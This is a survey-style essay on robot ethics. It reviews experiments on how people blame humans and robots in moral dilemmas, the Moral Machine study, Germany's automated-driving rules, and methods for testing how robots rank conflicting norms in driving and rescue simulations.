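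The same group then asked what sort of robot people had been imagining. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) added drawings to the story, so that participants saw a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot or a stationary computer. The table shows how many more points of blame an agent got for acting than for doing nothing. A negative number means more blame for doing nothing.

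| Experiment | People in the whole experiment | Human | Robot (mechanical or not pictured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, second experiment | 316 (both experiments) | 48 | 11 |
| 2016, first experiment, neutral wording | 633 | 20.1 | −7.4 |
| 2016, second experiment | 941 | 18.1 | 13.4 |
| 2016, third experiment, text only | 423 | 30.7 | 0 |
| 2016, third experiment, with drawings | 423 (same experiment) | 17.7 | −5.1 |

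The gap between human and robot is in the same direction in all three experiments, but the largest experiment found almost no gap, and the researchers call that result a failure to replicate. The third experiment is also weaker than it looks, because the p-value of 0.031 for its text-only version comes from a one-sided test. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none. The two-sided test that the researchers used for the version with drawings would give about 0.06 for the text-only version, and it gave 0.08 for the version with drawings. By the usual cut-off of 0.05, only the first experiment clearly found the asymmetry in blame, and there it explained about 2% of the variation in people's answers. None of the three found it in judgments of wrongness.

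Malle and Scheutz conclude that the asymmetry applies only to mechanical-looking robots, because people blamed the humanoid robot and the computer much as they blamed the human. This is possible, but the difference between the two robots in the first experiment was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Another group got a different result in *Moral Uncanny Valley*, which describes two experiments in which people judged identical choices by humans and by robots of varying uncanniness. According to Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception*, participants considered humanoid robots' decisions less ethical than those of either humans or traditional-looking robots. One group measured blame and the other the morality of the decision, so both could be right, but a manufacturer couldn't tell from these results whether a human-like face helps or hurts.

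Small changes in wording matter too. Half the participants in the first 2016 experiment read that the agent had to decide whether to "direct the train toward the single miner" rather than "switch the train onto the side rail". With this wording, the asymmetry in blame disappeared.

Scheutz and Malle told 199 people a version of the dilemma in which hitting the lone miner is what slows the train, so the agent uses one person's death as a means of saving four. More participants thought it wrong to act (36%) than not to act (16%), and acting also drew more blame (41.6 points against 21.5), but it made no difference whether the agent was a human or a robot. Scheutz and Malle suggest that people hold humans and robots to the same standard once killing becomes a means rather than a side effect. But their version also said that the agent directs the train "toward the single miner", the wording that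 removed the asymmetry between humans and robots in the other experiment, so that phrase alone might explain the result.

Participants then judged the other agent in the same situation. Of those who judged the human first, 14% thought it was wrong of him to do nothing, compared with 35% of those who had just judged a robot. Perhaps doing nothing seems more like a machine's failing after people have seen a machine do it. Because the share more than doubled with the order of the questions, these judgments are an unreliable basis for a design.

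### A missile strike, and a comparison with Japan

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) uses a military dilemma to separate what people think an agent should do from how much they blame it. A planned missile strike on a terrorist compound would endanger a child, and the agent can either launch the missile or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. Three studies, with 720, 549 and 556 participants, compared a human drone pilot with an artificial intelligence or an autonomous drone.

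More than 80% of those who were willing to judge the machines said that the agent should launch the strike, whichever of the three it was. But people blamed the human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, while they blamed the machine about equally for both. The researchers think this is because people see a pilot as part of a chain of command more readily than they do a machine. Superiors had backed the strike, so a pilot who launches can point to orders, while one who cancels has disobeyed them.

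If so, people in both cases made more allowances for the human's position than for the machine's. One can't sum up the experiments as a preference for humans to hold back and robots to act, because the human got less blame for doing nothing in the mine but less blame for acting in the strike.

Only 72% of participants were comfortable judging the artificial intelligence morally, and only 51% the autonomous drone. The comparison leaves out the rest, who may differ in other ways from those who were included, so part of the difference in blame could come from who remained in the sample. In the 2016 mine experiments, however, leaving out the people who refused to blame a robot hardly changed the results.

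In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray found a more general resistance. In six of their nine studies, people disliked the idea of machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because machines seem to lack a complete mind. This is compatible with the strike results, since someone can object to letting a drone decide and still think that a drone left to decide should launch the strike.

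All the early mine experiments used American participants. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) gave a similar dilemma to people in the United States and Japan. Participants in both countries blamed a robot more than a human for failing to sacrifice one person to save several. Japan has a reputation for being unusually fond of robots, so the similarity suggests that the difference in blame does not depend on a specifically American view of them. Both countries are rich, however, and the result may not hold elsewhere.

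### How well the asymmetry has held up

The most thorough test, by the same group, is *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2025), which reports 13 studies with 7,670 participants. The studies varied the kind of judgment, the wording, the role of the victim's death, the country, and whether participants were encouraged to empathise. People's norms for humans and robots were broadly similar. The one robust difference in blame was that people blamed humans less than robots for refusing to sacrifice one person for the good of many.

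This is narrower than the original claim, and the title of the 2015 paper, which says that people apply different moral norms to human and robot agents, no longer fits the evidence. The difference also no longer appears in the same place. In 2016, most of it came from people blaming the human more than the robot for acting. In the first of those experiments, the human received 24 points more blame than the mechanical robot for switching the train, but only 4 points less for doing nothing. One reason may be that participants who thought it absurd to blame a machine often set the scale to zero, which lowered the robot's average in both cases.

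The researchers tentatively suggest that people appreciate how impossible the choice is for a human and forgive him for not being able to go through with it, but don't extend this sympathy to a robot. They acknowledge that the evidence for this is mixed.

Other groups have found different patterns. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants who read a trolley problem judged an AI more harshly than a human whichever option it took. In a second experiment, where the agent had to push someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley, judgments depended on the agent's action, not on whether it was a human or an AI. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 people, covering driving, medicine and the military. Participants blamed agents that broke a norm more than agents that kept it, and it made no difference whether the agents were human.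 When two agents were involved, the more people blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

*Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 people and a web survey of about 19,000. In its sea rescue dilemma, a rescuer can save either two drunk people who caused an accident or the one innocent person they endangered. Participants thought better of a robot that saved the innocent person. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* adds that they accepted either choice from a human lifeguard. When all the victims were equally innocent or equally guilty, people preferred the robot to save two. So people care about who caused the danger as well as how many lives a robot saves, and a designer who only counted lives would leave out that norm.

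### Patients who refuse their medicine

Few robots will ever have to choose between one death and four. It is much more likely that a care robot will have a patient who won't take a pill, and will have to choose between protecting the patient's health and respecting their decision.

*Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines*, from the Psychology of Technology Institute, describes experiments in which Michael Laakasuo and colleagues gave participants a story about such a dilemma. A chief physician orders an experienced and trustworthy nurse to medicate an unwilling patient. The nurse refuses out of respect for the patient's autonomy, knowing that the patient can do without the medicine. In other versions, the nurse obeys or is a robot. In four experiments with 2,150 people, along with a small field study, participants approved about equally of a human nurse who forced the medicine on the patient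 and one who didn't, but they tolerated a robot only when it didn't force the medicine. This didn't depend on how competent the robot seemed or whether the patient later died.

University of Helsinki's *Can robots have morals?* interprets the study as showing that medical AI needs human sensitivity and empathy before patients will accept its decisions as they accept a person's. A simpler explanation may be that forcing medicine on someone is a serious intrusion, and people want to be able to hold whoever does it to account.

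The most important fact in the story is that the patient can manage without the drug. The philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson designed a robot around that fact. According to AZoRobotics, they programmed a small humanoid robot called Nao to remind patients to take their medicine and to weigh the risk of a missed dose against the patient's right to refuse. If the drug is a painkiller, the robot accepts the refusal. If the patient can't safely skip the drug, a robot needs some other response. Calling a nurse is an obvious one, because it respects the patient more than force does and protects them better than giving up. It seems likely that people would like that option best, but an experiment that offers only "force" and "don't force" can't show whether they would.

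Approval is also different from trust. In *Ethics 4.0* (2023), participants judged a human or robot carer facing a similar refusal. They considered a carer who respected the patient's autonomy warmer, but less competent and less trustworthy, than one who put the patient's health first. In such cases, a manufacturer would have to choose between making its robot seem trustworthy and making it seem kind.

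Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, ran eight experiments with 5,837 people. In the basic story, a man has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident and will probably never wake up. A human or robot doctor either turns off his life support or keeps it on. Participants approved less of a robot that turned it off than of a human who did the same. When the doctor kept it on, they approved equally of the robot and the human. In the first study, with 628 people after exclusions, this interaction between the type of doctor and the decision explained about 2% of the variation in approval, which is as small as the effect in the mine.

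The difference persisted when the AI only recommended the decision and a human carried it out. It disappeared when a conscious patient asked to die. Doubts about the machine's competence and its ability to explain its decisions accounted for part of the difference.

People are stricter with a robot that acts in the hospital stories, but they were stricter with one that didn't act in the mine. One after-the-fact explanation is that acting saves four people in the mine, whereas in the hospital it overrides a patient or ends a life. Laakasuo and colleagues write that none of their hypotheses held up consistently and that no existing theory predicts when people will judge humans and robots differently. Without such a theory, a designer can't work out from these studies how people would judge a robot in an untested conflict, such as broken glass during a phone call.

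### The Moral Machine

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, surveyed the public on a far larger scale. On their website, visitors decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes would hit. The site was available in ten languages, and people from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions.

The scenarios varied nine factors: humans or pets, many people or few, young or old, men or women, fit or less fit, high or low social status, crossing legally or illegally, passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car stayed on course or swerved. Because the website combined these at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately.

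Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones, so about three choices in four favoured the young. They had moderate preferences for sparing people who were crossing legally and people of high status, such as executives over the homeless. Whether the car had to swerve had little effect on their choices, although the difference between acting and not acting is central to the mine experiments.

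Countries fell into three broad groups. The western group contains North America and much of Europe, the eastern group includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the southern group consists largely of Latin America and countries with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the eastern group and stronger in the southern group, which also had a weaker preference for humans over pets. People in countries with greater economic inequality distinguished more between high and low status, and people in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally.

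The visitors had chosen to take part, and many were young, college-educated men, so the 40 million decisions don't come from a representative sample. The scenarios also differ from anything a real car will face, because a car can only estimate the probabilities of hitting someone and of killing them, and its cameras can't tell whether a person in a suit is an executive.

The most damaging criticism is that visitors had to choose which of two groups would die, so those who thought a car should ignore age had no way to say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, added the option of treating both groups equally, and most people chose it for personal traits such as age, sex and status. In their reply, Awad and colleagues defended the forced choice, arguing that people's choices in concrete cases can differ from the principle they endorse when asked directly.

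They have a point, because people who were truly indifferent would have picked at random, and random picks can't produce a gap of 49 percentage points. Many visitors must have leaned towards the young. But a leaning that appears only when there is no other way to choose is a tie-breaker, and a person can have one and still object to a car that considers age. Someone choosing between two job applicants they find equally good may pick the one who went to their own school without wanting the company to make this a rule. Designers are writing rules, so Bigman and Gray's question is more relevant to them.

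### From judgments to a design

Even if people do blame robots differently, a manufacturer could not defend programming its robots to do whatever earns the least blame. In the first appearance experiment, people blamed the mechanical robot 7.4 points more for doing nothing, and the humanoid robot 10.3 points more for acting. A manufacturer trying to minimize blame would therefore program the mechanical robot to switch the train and the humanoid one not to, so whether four miners lived would depend on the shape of the robot's casing. The effect of wording leads to the same kind of absurdity, since the robot's best choice would depend on how a journalist later described the event.

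Blame can also depend on more than what people think the robot should have done. If people blame a robot more than a human for holding back only because they feel no sympathy for it, they are not demanding that robots make more sacrifices than humans. The finding that people apply broadly the same norms to both supports this interpretation. A more sensible response would be to have the robot explain why it didn't act, rather than change how it ranks norms.

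In Meier and colleagues' studies, blaming one agent reduced the blame for the other, so a company whose robot looks like a responsible agent could escape some of the criticism it deserves for ranking the norms badly. In earlier mine experiments, 25% to 35% of participants refused to treat the robot as a moral agent or held its programmers responsible. These participants seem right as far as the robot's priorities are concerned.

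#### What people prefer and what they would accept

Surveys about how robots should act can support different designs depending on whether they ask what is moral or what people would buy. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) found that 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians, yet participants would rather buy a car that protected its passengers.

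An alternative is to ask what people would accept once they had heard the reasons. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a demanding version of this, on which an act is wrong if it violates any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The broken-glass case shows why acceptance can be a better standard than preference. The person on the phone would prefer not to be interrupted, but they will almost certainly accept the interruption once they hear about the glass, and they would be angry if the robot had respected their preference.

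Reasons seem to change people's judgments. In Laakasuo and colleagues' last two studies, people approved more of an AI doctor's decision when it seemed competent or could explain itself. But a persuasive explanation can also win acceptance for a bad decision. Jackson and Williams found that even a clarifying question from a robot made people more tolerant of knocking over a computer. When a robot persuades people to accept its choices, it partly produces the approval that its designers then cite as evidence. A test of public approval is useful only if it also gives people the reasons for the rejected option, preferably through someone with no financial interest in robots.

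#### Whether hypothetical choices predict real ones

Nearly all these participants read a story on a screen. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) tested whether answers to hypothetical dilemmas predict behaviour. They told students that five mice in a cage were about to get a painful electric shock, and that pressing a button would send it to a single mouse in another cage instead. No mouse was actually shocked. Of the students who faced the real cages, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of those who only imagined the situation said they would. Individual students' earlier answers to hypothetical dilemmas didn't predict whether they pressed the button.

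Reactions to robots may change in the same way. *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021) found that people online were more willing to punish a robot than to blame it, while people in the laboratory wanted to do neither. If that holds more widely, online experiments exaggerate how harshly people would treat a real robot. Researchers can't repeat the mine experiment with a real train, but they can watch how a patient reacts when a care or household robot accepts or questions a refusal, so they have little reason to study these robots through stories alone.

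#### Whether a majority can settle a priority

A majority may not have a consistent ranking to offer. Suppose three residents rank the cleaning robot's lesser norms like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Don't interrupt | Keep clean | Avoid damage |
| Ben | Keep clean | Avoid damage | Don't interrupt |
| Cleo | Avoid damage | Don't interrupt | Keep clean |

Two of the three residents rank not interrupting above cleaning, two rank cleaning above avoiding damage, and two rank avoiding damage above not interrupting. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each resident's ranking is consistent, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. A rulebook can't contain such a cycle unless it treats all three norms as equal. Somebody has to decide how to combine the votes, and that decision can determine the result.

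Even a clear and consistent majority doesn't always have the right to decide. If most of a household wants the vacuuming done in the evening, that is a good reason to do it then, as long as the others get their turn on something else. But it is different when the majority is choosing who gets hurt. Old people are a minority in most countries, and they have no reason to accept a higher risk of death just because three choices in four went against them. People who lose under a rule are owed a justification other than having been outnumbered.

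In June 2017, before the Moral Machine results appeared, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's federal transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The ninth prohibits distinguishing between people by personal features, such as age, sex or physical or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable. The commission also forbade offsetting victims against one another, although it said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Another rule places human life above animals and property. The commission therefore agreed with the Moral Machine's visitors about pets, agreed only partly about numbers, and rejected their preference for the young. In 2021, Germany wrote the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics into its road traffic law.

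A designer can't implement this rule by reordering norms, because it concerns the violation metric for injuries. The score must stay the same if two potential victims trade places:

v(A is hit, B is not) = v(B is hit, A is not)

The energy metric of Censi and colleagues passes this test, since a given impact transfers almost the same energy whoever it hits (body weight makes a very small difference). A metric based on expected injuries fails it. Old people's bones break more easily, so a car that minimised expected injuries would steer towards the younger of two pedestrians. The Moral Machine's visitors wanted the opposite, but the car would still be choosing its victim by age.

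The rule still allows a robot to consider age in some cases. A cleaning robot may stay farther from a crawling baby than from an adult and be quicker to warn a toddler's parents about broken glass, because this extra care doesn't shift the danger onto anyone else.

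## Testing a robot's choices against human judgments and in simulation

Robot tests usually measure how often a robot finishes its task and how often it breaks a rule. In the broken-glass case, every robot breaks at least one norm, so counting violations may not separate a sensible robot from a bad one. A test of conflict handling has to contain situations in which the robot cannot satisfy all its norms. Testers can confirm this with the same probability calculation that detects conflicts. They should also include a near copy of each situation without the conflict, such as the same room and phone call but no glass, so that a robot that interrupts every call does not pass.

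The test also needs a standard, set in advance, for deciding which violation is better. The standard could be what most people prefer, a ranking of the norms, or a required result for each norm. Without one, testers can find something to praise in almost any behaviour.

Finally, the robot has to record which norm decided each choice. Suppose it warns the person instead of vacuuming because speaking uses less battery. It has made the right choice for the wrong reason, and it might let somebody walk into the glass if it had to drive a long way to give the warning.

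### Comparing a rulebook with a crowd of drivers

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, used people's preferences as the standard. They simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic scenarios and showed 65 annotators pairs of videos in which a car handled the same scenario in two ways. The annotators, who had all driven more than 20,000 miles in North America, picked the more reasonable drive. They made 40,560 judgments on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair. The average drive broke 4 of 14 rules and about 4% of drives broke none, so the annotators usually had to choose between two drives that both broke rules.

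The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the judgments into a score for each drive, and counted the higher-scoring drive in each pair as the right answer. They then tested a rulebook that experts had written without seeing the data. It left 118 pairs unranked, and its rankings matched the crowd's on 78.9% of the others.

The rulebook's score was 21 percentage points short of perfect, but only about 5 points below a typical annotator's. Among annotators who judged at least ten pairs, the median agreement with the crowd was 84.1%. The annotators had a slight advantage, because their own votes helped determine the right answers.

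However, a rulebook could in principle exceed 84.1% and match the crowd every time, because the crowd has one preferred drive in each pair. How much a mistake matters depends on how divided the annotators were. For the following comparison, a small decision tree trained on the data chose between the drives that the rulebook left unranked. The most accurate trained model was the random forest, which combines many decision trees.

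| Annotators who preferred the more popular drive | Pairs | Rulebook with decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 57.4% | 60.9% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 66.2% | 65.2% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| over 90% | 763 | 86.8% | 93.3% |

A mistake in the first row means little, since nearly half the annotators made the same choice. In the last row, the rulebook and its decision tree contradicted more than nine in ten annotators on roughly 100 pairs. Engineers should look first at those pairs, which make up about a quarter of all the mistakes made by the rulebook and tree.

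Leaving pairs unranked can also make a rulebook look better than it is. If a coin toss had decided each of the 118 unranked pairs, the rulebook's expected agreement would have been 76.9% instead of 78.9%. A rulebook that ranked only the easiest tenth of the pairs might score close to 100%, so testers should always report how many pairs a rulebook leaves unranked.

The agreement rate also counts every mistake equally, however serious. In one pair of videos, the car hits a pedestrian in the first and another vehicle in the second. Of 34 annotators, 29 preferred the collision with the vehicle, and the rulebook also ranked it as better. The random forest ranked hitting the pedestrian as better, even though it agreed with people more often overall than the rulebook did, at 82.3%.

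Some disagreements revealed faults in the rulebook. In one scenario, the car could either stray slightly onto the wrong side of the road or pass much too close to a vehicle on its right. The rulebook favored the close pass because it ranked staying on the correct side above keeping a safe distance, but all 14 annotators preferred the slight stray. A trivial difference on a higher-ranked norm had decided the choice, so Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations below a threshold learned from data.

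In another scenario, the rulebook penalised a car for driving too close to pedestrians on the pavement, but none of the 14 annotators seemed to mind how close it was, so the required distance was probably too large. The data also showed that the experts had forgotten a rule about giving way to people on a crossing. A tester who responded to every disagreement by reordering the rules would have missed both problems.

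The scenarios had sunny weather and no traffic lights or bicycles, and the other road users never reacted to the car. The videos didn't always show clearly whether a collision had occurred, which may explain some of the five votes for hitting the pedestrian.

### Changing the order and the definitions

*ScenicRules* uses the same judgments to test a different rulebook, which groups similar rules and ranks the groups. Without training, the rulebook agreed with the crowd on 80.9% of pairs, close to the random forest's 82.3%. Adjusting details such as the required distances raised agreement to 81.8%. The researchers tested these adjustments on scenarios they had not used for tuning, so the small gain should carry over to similar traffic.

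Agreement rose to about 86% when the researchers chose a separate order of groups for each scenario. But they describe no held-out data for this step, and their published procedure measures agreement on the same judgments it uses to choose the order. They kept the safety-critical group at the top, which leaves 24 possible orders of the other four groups, while the average scenario has only about 18 pairs. With so few pairs, the best of these orders will fit well partly by luck. The 86% therefore shows how closely a tuned rulebook can fit known judgments, but not how well it would predict new ones. A fairer test would leave some pairs from each scenario out of the tuning and measure agreement on those.

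One scenario nevertheless gives a good reason to change the order. Several pedestrians walk close to the car, and under the default rulebook, the car would change lanes to keep more distance from them. Most annotators wanted the car to hold its course. The pedestrians had caused the lack of distance, and a sudden manoeuvre would have made the car harder to predict. The tuned rulebook ranks predictability above distance in this scenario. Another solution is to keep the order and count a lack of distance against the car only if the car caused it. That seems better, because it would also work in scenarios for which nobody has tuned the rulebook.

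The definitions of the rules affect the results too. The researchers tried three changes and counted how often the rulebook's preference changed, and how often a different rule decided it:

| Change | Agreement with the crowd | Different preference | Different deciding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.97% | – | – |
| Add up all lapses in distance from vehicles instead of taking the worst | 80.92% | 6 | 1 |
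| Classify vehicles as in front, left or right by the car's heading instead of its future path | 81.63% | 23 | 251 |
| Require only the car's centre to be on the correct side of the road | 78.95% | 69 | 171 |

The second change hardly affected which drives the rulebook ranked higher, but it changed the deciding rule 251 times. A tester comparing only the choices would have thought the two versions almost identical, but an accident investigator would get a different explanation from each.

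*ScenicRules* also includes a program that searches for situations where a driving agent breaks the rules. The researchers ran it on 200 common scenarios and 27 based on real accidents, trying 30 variations of each with different details, such as speeds. They tested an agent trained by reinforcement learning and a simple planner that follows a given path. In common scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, the trained agent broke at least one rule in 96.9% of runs and the planner in 76.6%. In the accident scenarios, each broke at least one rule in more than 92% of runs.

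These figures don't estimate how often the agents would break rules in ordinary traffic, because the program searched for situations in which they would break them. They also don't show how many violations were avoidable. When an oncoming car turned left across the agent's path, the agent hit it in one run and swerved off the road in another. In the second run, the agent broke the rules about lanes and the edge of the road, but swerving may have been the best available choice. To find out, a tester would have to search for a better drive, as Xiao and colleagues do when they judge drives after the fact.

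### Scoring agents against a fixed ranking

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents trained by reinforcement learning follow a ranking of norms, rather than asking people about individual choices. The benchmark contains 98 variations of the trolley problem on small grids. An agent has to reach a goal and can pull levers or push people, animals and robots on the way. The program scores the task and the norms separately, so an agent can reach its goal efficiently and still get a very poor moral score.

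Each norm gets a score Mᵢ between 0 and 1, with 1 for full compliance. The overall score is the weighted average

Σ wᵢMᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The lowest norm has weight 1. Going up the ranking, the weight of each norm is

(sum of all lower weights + 1) / β

where β is the smallest difference in a norm's score that should count. For differences of at least this size, the weights act like a fixed ranking.

In one task, a trolley will kill five people. The agent can divert it to a track with three people on it, or push one person in front of it. Suppose that the norm against pushing people ranks above the norm to minimise deaths. With β at 0.01, the weights are 200 and 1, and the formula gives these scores:

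| Action | Deaths | Not pushing | Minimising deaths | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.995 |
| Divert the trolley | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.997 |
| Push the person | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.004 |

Diverting the trolley is the right answer under this ranking, but an agent that does nothing and lets two more people die scores only 0.002 less. Almost any failure on the lower-ranked norm is therefore hard to see in the overall score. If minimising deaths ranks first, pushing is the right answer, but it scores only 0.796 because somebody still dies. A tester needs to know the best possible score in each task to judge whether a result is good or bad.

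Rosen and colleagues report results for 14 combinations of tasks and rankings. An agent trained only to reach the goal scored between 0.019 and 0.520. A second agent had the moral cost of its actions subtracted from its reward during training. It scored best in all 14 cases, between 0.786 and 0.996. A third agent learned to maximise its reward while keeping the moral cost under a limit, and scored between 0.470 and 0.906.

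In one of these cases, an agent that moved at random scored 0.955, higher than the 0.849 scored by the agent with the cost limit. The ranking in that case prohibits directly harming people, and a random agent probably doesn't push anyone very often. Comparing every result with a random agent's is an easy way to avoid crediting a robot for a score that aimless movement could also achieve.

The scores for individual norms are more informative. Under rankings that included self-protection, the two agents with high overall scores protected people almost perfectly but protected themselves badly. The agent trained only to reach the goal did the reverse. Some self-sacrifice is correct in these tasks because saving people sometimes requires it, but the scores alone don't show whether the agents also let themselves be hit when this saved nobody.

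### Five designs for a rescue robot

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares designs that differ in when a robot may depart from its orders. In the simulation, a rescue vehicle moves around a 20-by-20 grid with five people and five 4-by-4 hazard zones. A user tells it to rescue a particular person. It can carry two people at a time and must pick each one up within 45 time units. Entering a hazard zone breaks a norm.

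The researchers ran five designs on the same 1,000 random grids. They measured whether the vehicle rescued the assigned person, how many people it rescued in total, how often it entered a hazard square, and how long it took. In one version of the test, entering a hazard square took six time units instead of one. In the other, it took no extra time, with these results:

| Design | When it leaves its route to help others | Enters hazards | Rescued the assigned person |
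|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Never | Yes | 100% |
| Utilitarian | When a formula favours it | Yes | 63.3% |
| Deontic | Never | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | When a formula favours it | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | As above, but only if it can still reach the assigned person in time | No | 81.1% |

The dutiful vehicle rescued 1.54 people on average, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic one, so keeping its commitment to one person didn't reduce the number of people it saved. One reason may be that the formula scores the situation at the moment of the next pickup, so it can miss a deadline that will pass soon afterwards. The formula gives 50 points for each person on board and subtracts 100 for each death. The comparison is imperfect because the dutiful vehicle could make only one extra rescue per mission, while the other design had no such limit.

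Muñoz-Avila and colleagues consider the dutiful design the best balanced, but its hazard norm kept it from reaching some people. The amoral vehicle, which lacks that norm, reached the assigned person every time, while the dutiful one failed in 19% of cases. Hazards cover up to 80 of the 400 squares, so in most of those failures the vehicle probably left the person inside a hazard zone. In this version of the test, entering would have done no harm and taken no extra time. Many people would say that a rescue robot should go in, but the four measures can't determine whether it should, because nobody has ranked them.

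When hazards did take extra time, the amoral vehicle's success rate fell to 72.6%, while the deontic vehicle's was 81.3%, so the norm seemed to help with the task. Running both versions was useful because a tester who saw only the one with the delay might have concluded that this norm never conflicts with rescuing people.

### The robot that saved neither

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested a rescue robot in physical experiments. Small wheeled robots played the humans and drove towards a "hole", a marked area they could not detect. The rescuer could save one by getting in its way, which made it turn aside to avoid a collision. Every half second, the rescuer simulated about 30 possible actions, each over the next ten seconds, and chose one.

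When one robot was in danger, the rescuer saved it in every run. The researchers then sent two robots towards the hole from equal distances. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, so it saved at least one in 58% of runs. It had enough time to save one, as Winfield (2014) explains in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, but it sometimes started towards one robot, turned towards the other and reached neither.

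The rescuer had no memory of its earlier choices. Its program gave higher scores to actions that took it closer to a robot in danger, but when two robots were in equally urgent danger, neither had a lasting advantage. A slight change in position could reverse the choice half a second later. In the successful runs, small differences in starting times and positions favoured one of the robots long enough for a rescue. An overhead tracking system supplied every robot's position, so poor sensing didn't cause the failures.

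Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the two, but left it out because they thought this was a question for ethicists rather than engineers. That is reasonable for a rule that would favour, say, children over adults, but a coin toss favours nobody and is surely better than letting both fall in. The robot would have to toss the coin once and stick to the result, because tossing it again every half second would cause more dithering.

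Another remedy is to have the robot continue towards the first person unless the other option becomes better by some margin or the first person is out of danger. The dutiful vehicle's commitment to its assigned person works in a similar way. A planner that compares whole courses of action could also avoid the problem, since it would predict that going back and forth saves nobody.

Checking each choice separately might not have revealed the fault. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the robot's decision program with an explicit order that put humans before robots. They then tested it with a model checker, which examines every possible run of a system. They gave the decision program a choice of four actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes, making 65,536 cases. The model checker proved that the decision program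 never chose an action that would let a human fall into the hole unless every other action would too.

Dennis and colleagues also placed the program in a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole and two humans. They proved that if a human was in danger and the robot had a safe path to them, that human never fell into the hole. But the second human still fell in with a probability of about 72%. The robot's first move took it to a corner near its goal, with the hole between it and the second human. It then had no safe path, so the guarantee no longer applied. The program simulated only one action at a time, so it couldn't predict that a move that was harmless in itself would make a later rescue impossible. This resembles norm avoidance, in which an agent brings about an exception to its duty, but here the robot did so by accident, because of where its goal was.

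### Warning signs

Testers can look for dithering by counting how often a robot changes its aim when nothing important has changed. They should use situations with two nearly equal options and repeat them with small variations, because a robot can do well once by luck. They can compare the robot with one that picks either option at the start and sticks to it. If the second robot does better, the switching is the problem. For the cleaning robot, testers could put broken glass in two rooms and have a person walk towards each.

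A short test can easily miss that a robot is neglecting a low-priority norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot warns the person and then leaves the glass on the floor forever, but no single step looks wrong. A simulation of several weeks would expose the neglect. Testers should also count how many choices each norm decided. If a norm never decided any, they can create a situation in which every option satisfies the higher norms equally. If the robot still ignores the low-priority norm, it has a fault. If it follows the norm only in that situation, the higher norms may be measured so finely that options almost never tie on them.

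Some of a robot's choices depend on constants that engineers set for technical reasons, such as the discount factor, time step or search radius. For example, whether the cleaning robot warns the person or vacuums depends on the discount factor. Testers can rerun each situation with slightly different constants and see which choices change. A change is harmless if people would accept either choice. Otherwise, whoever approves the robot's weights should also approve the constant.

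A robot's explanation may also fail to match the computation behind its choice. Suppose the cleaning robot stays silent and gives the person's phone call as the reason. The tester can end the call and change nothing else. If the robot still stays silent, the call was not the whole reason. Deleting the norm about phone calls would be a weaker test of a ranking, because a lower-ranked norm might then produce the same choice.

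Logs make this easier if they contain enough detail. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) puts a humanoid robot's ethical checks in a separate layer that engineers can examine on its own. However, the layer combines the predicted outcomes for the robot and the human into a single number. A log of that number would show that one action scored 0.8 and another 0.6, but not whether the difference came from the human's safety or the robot's own.
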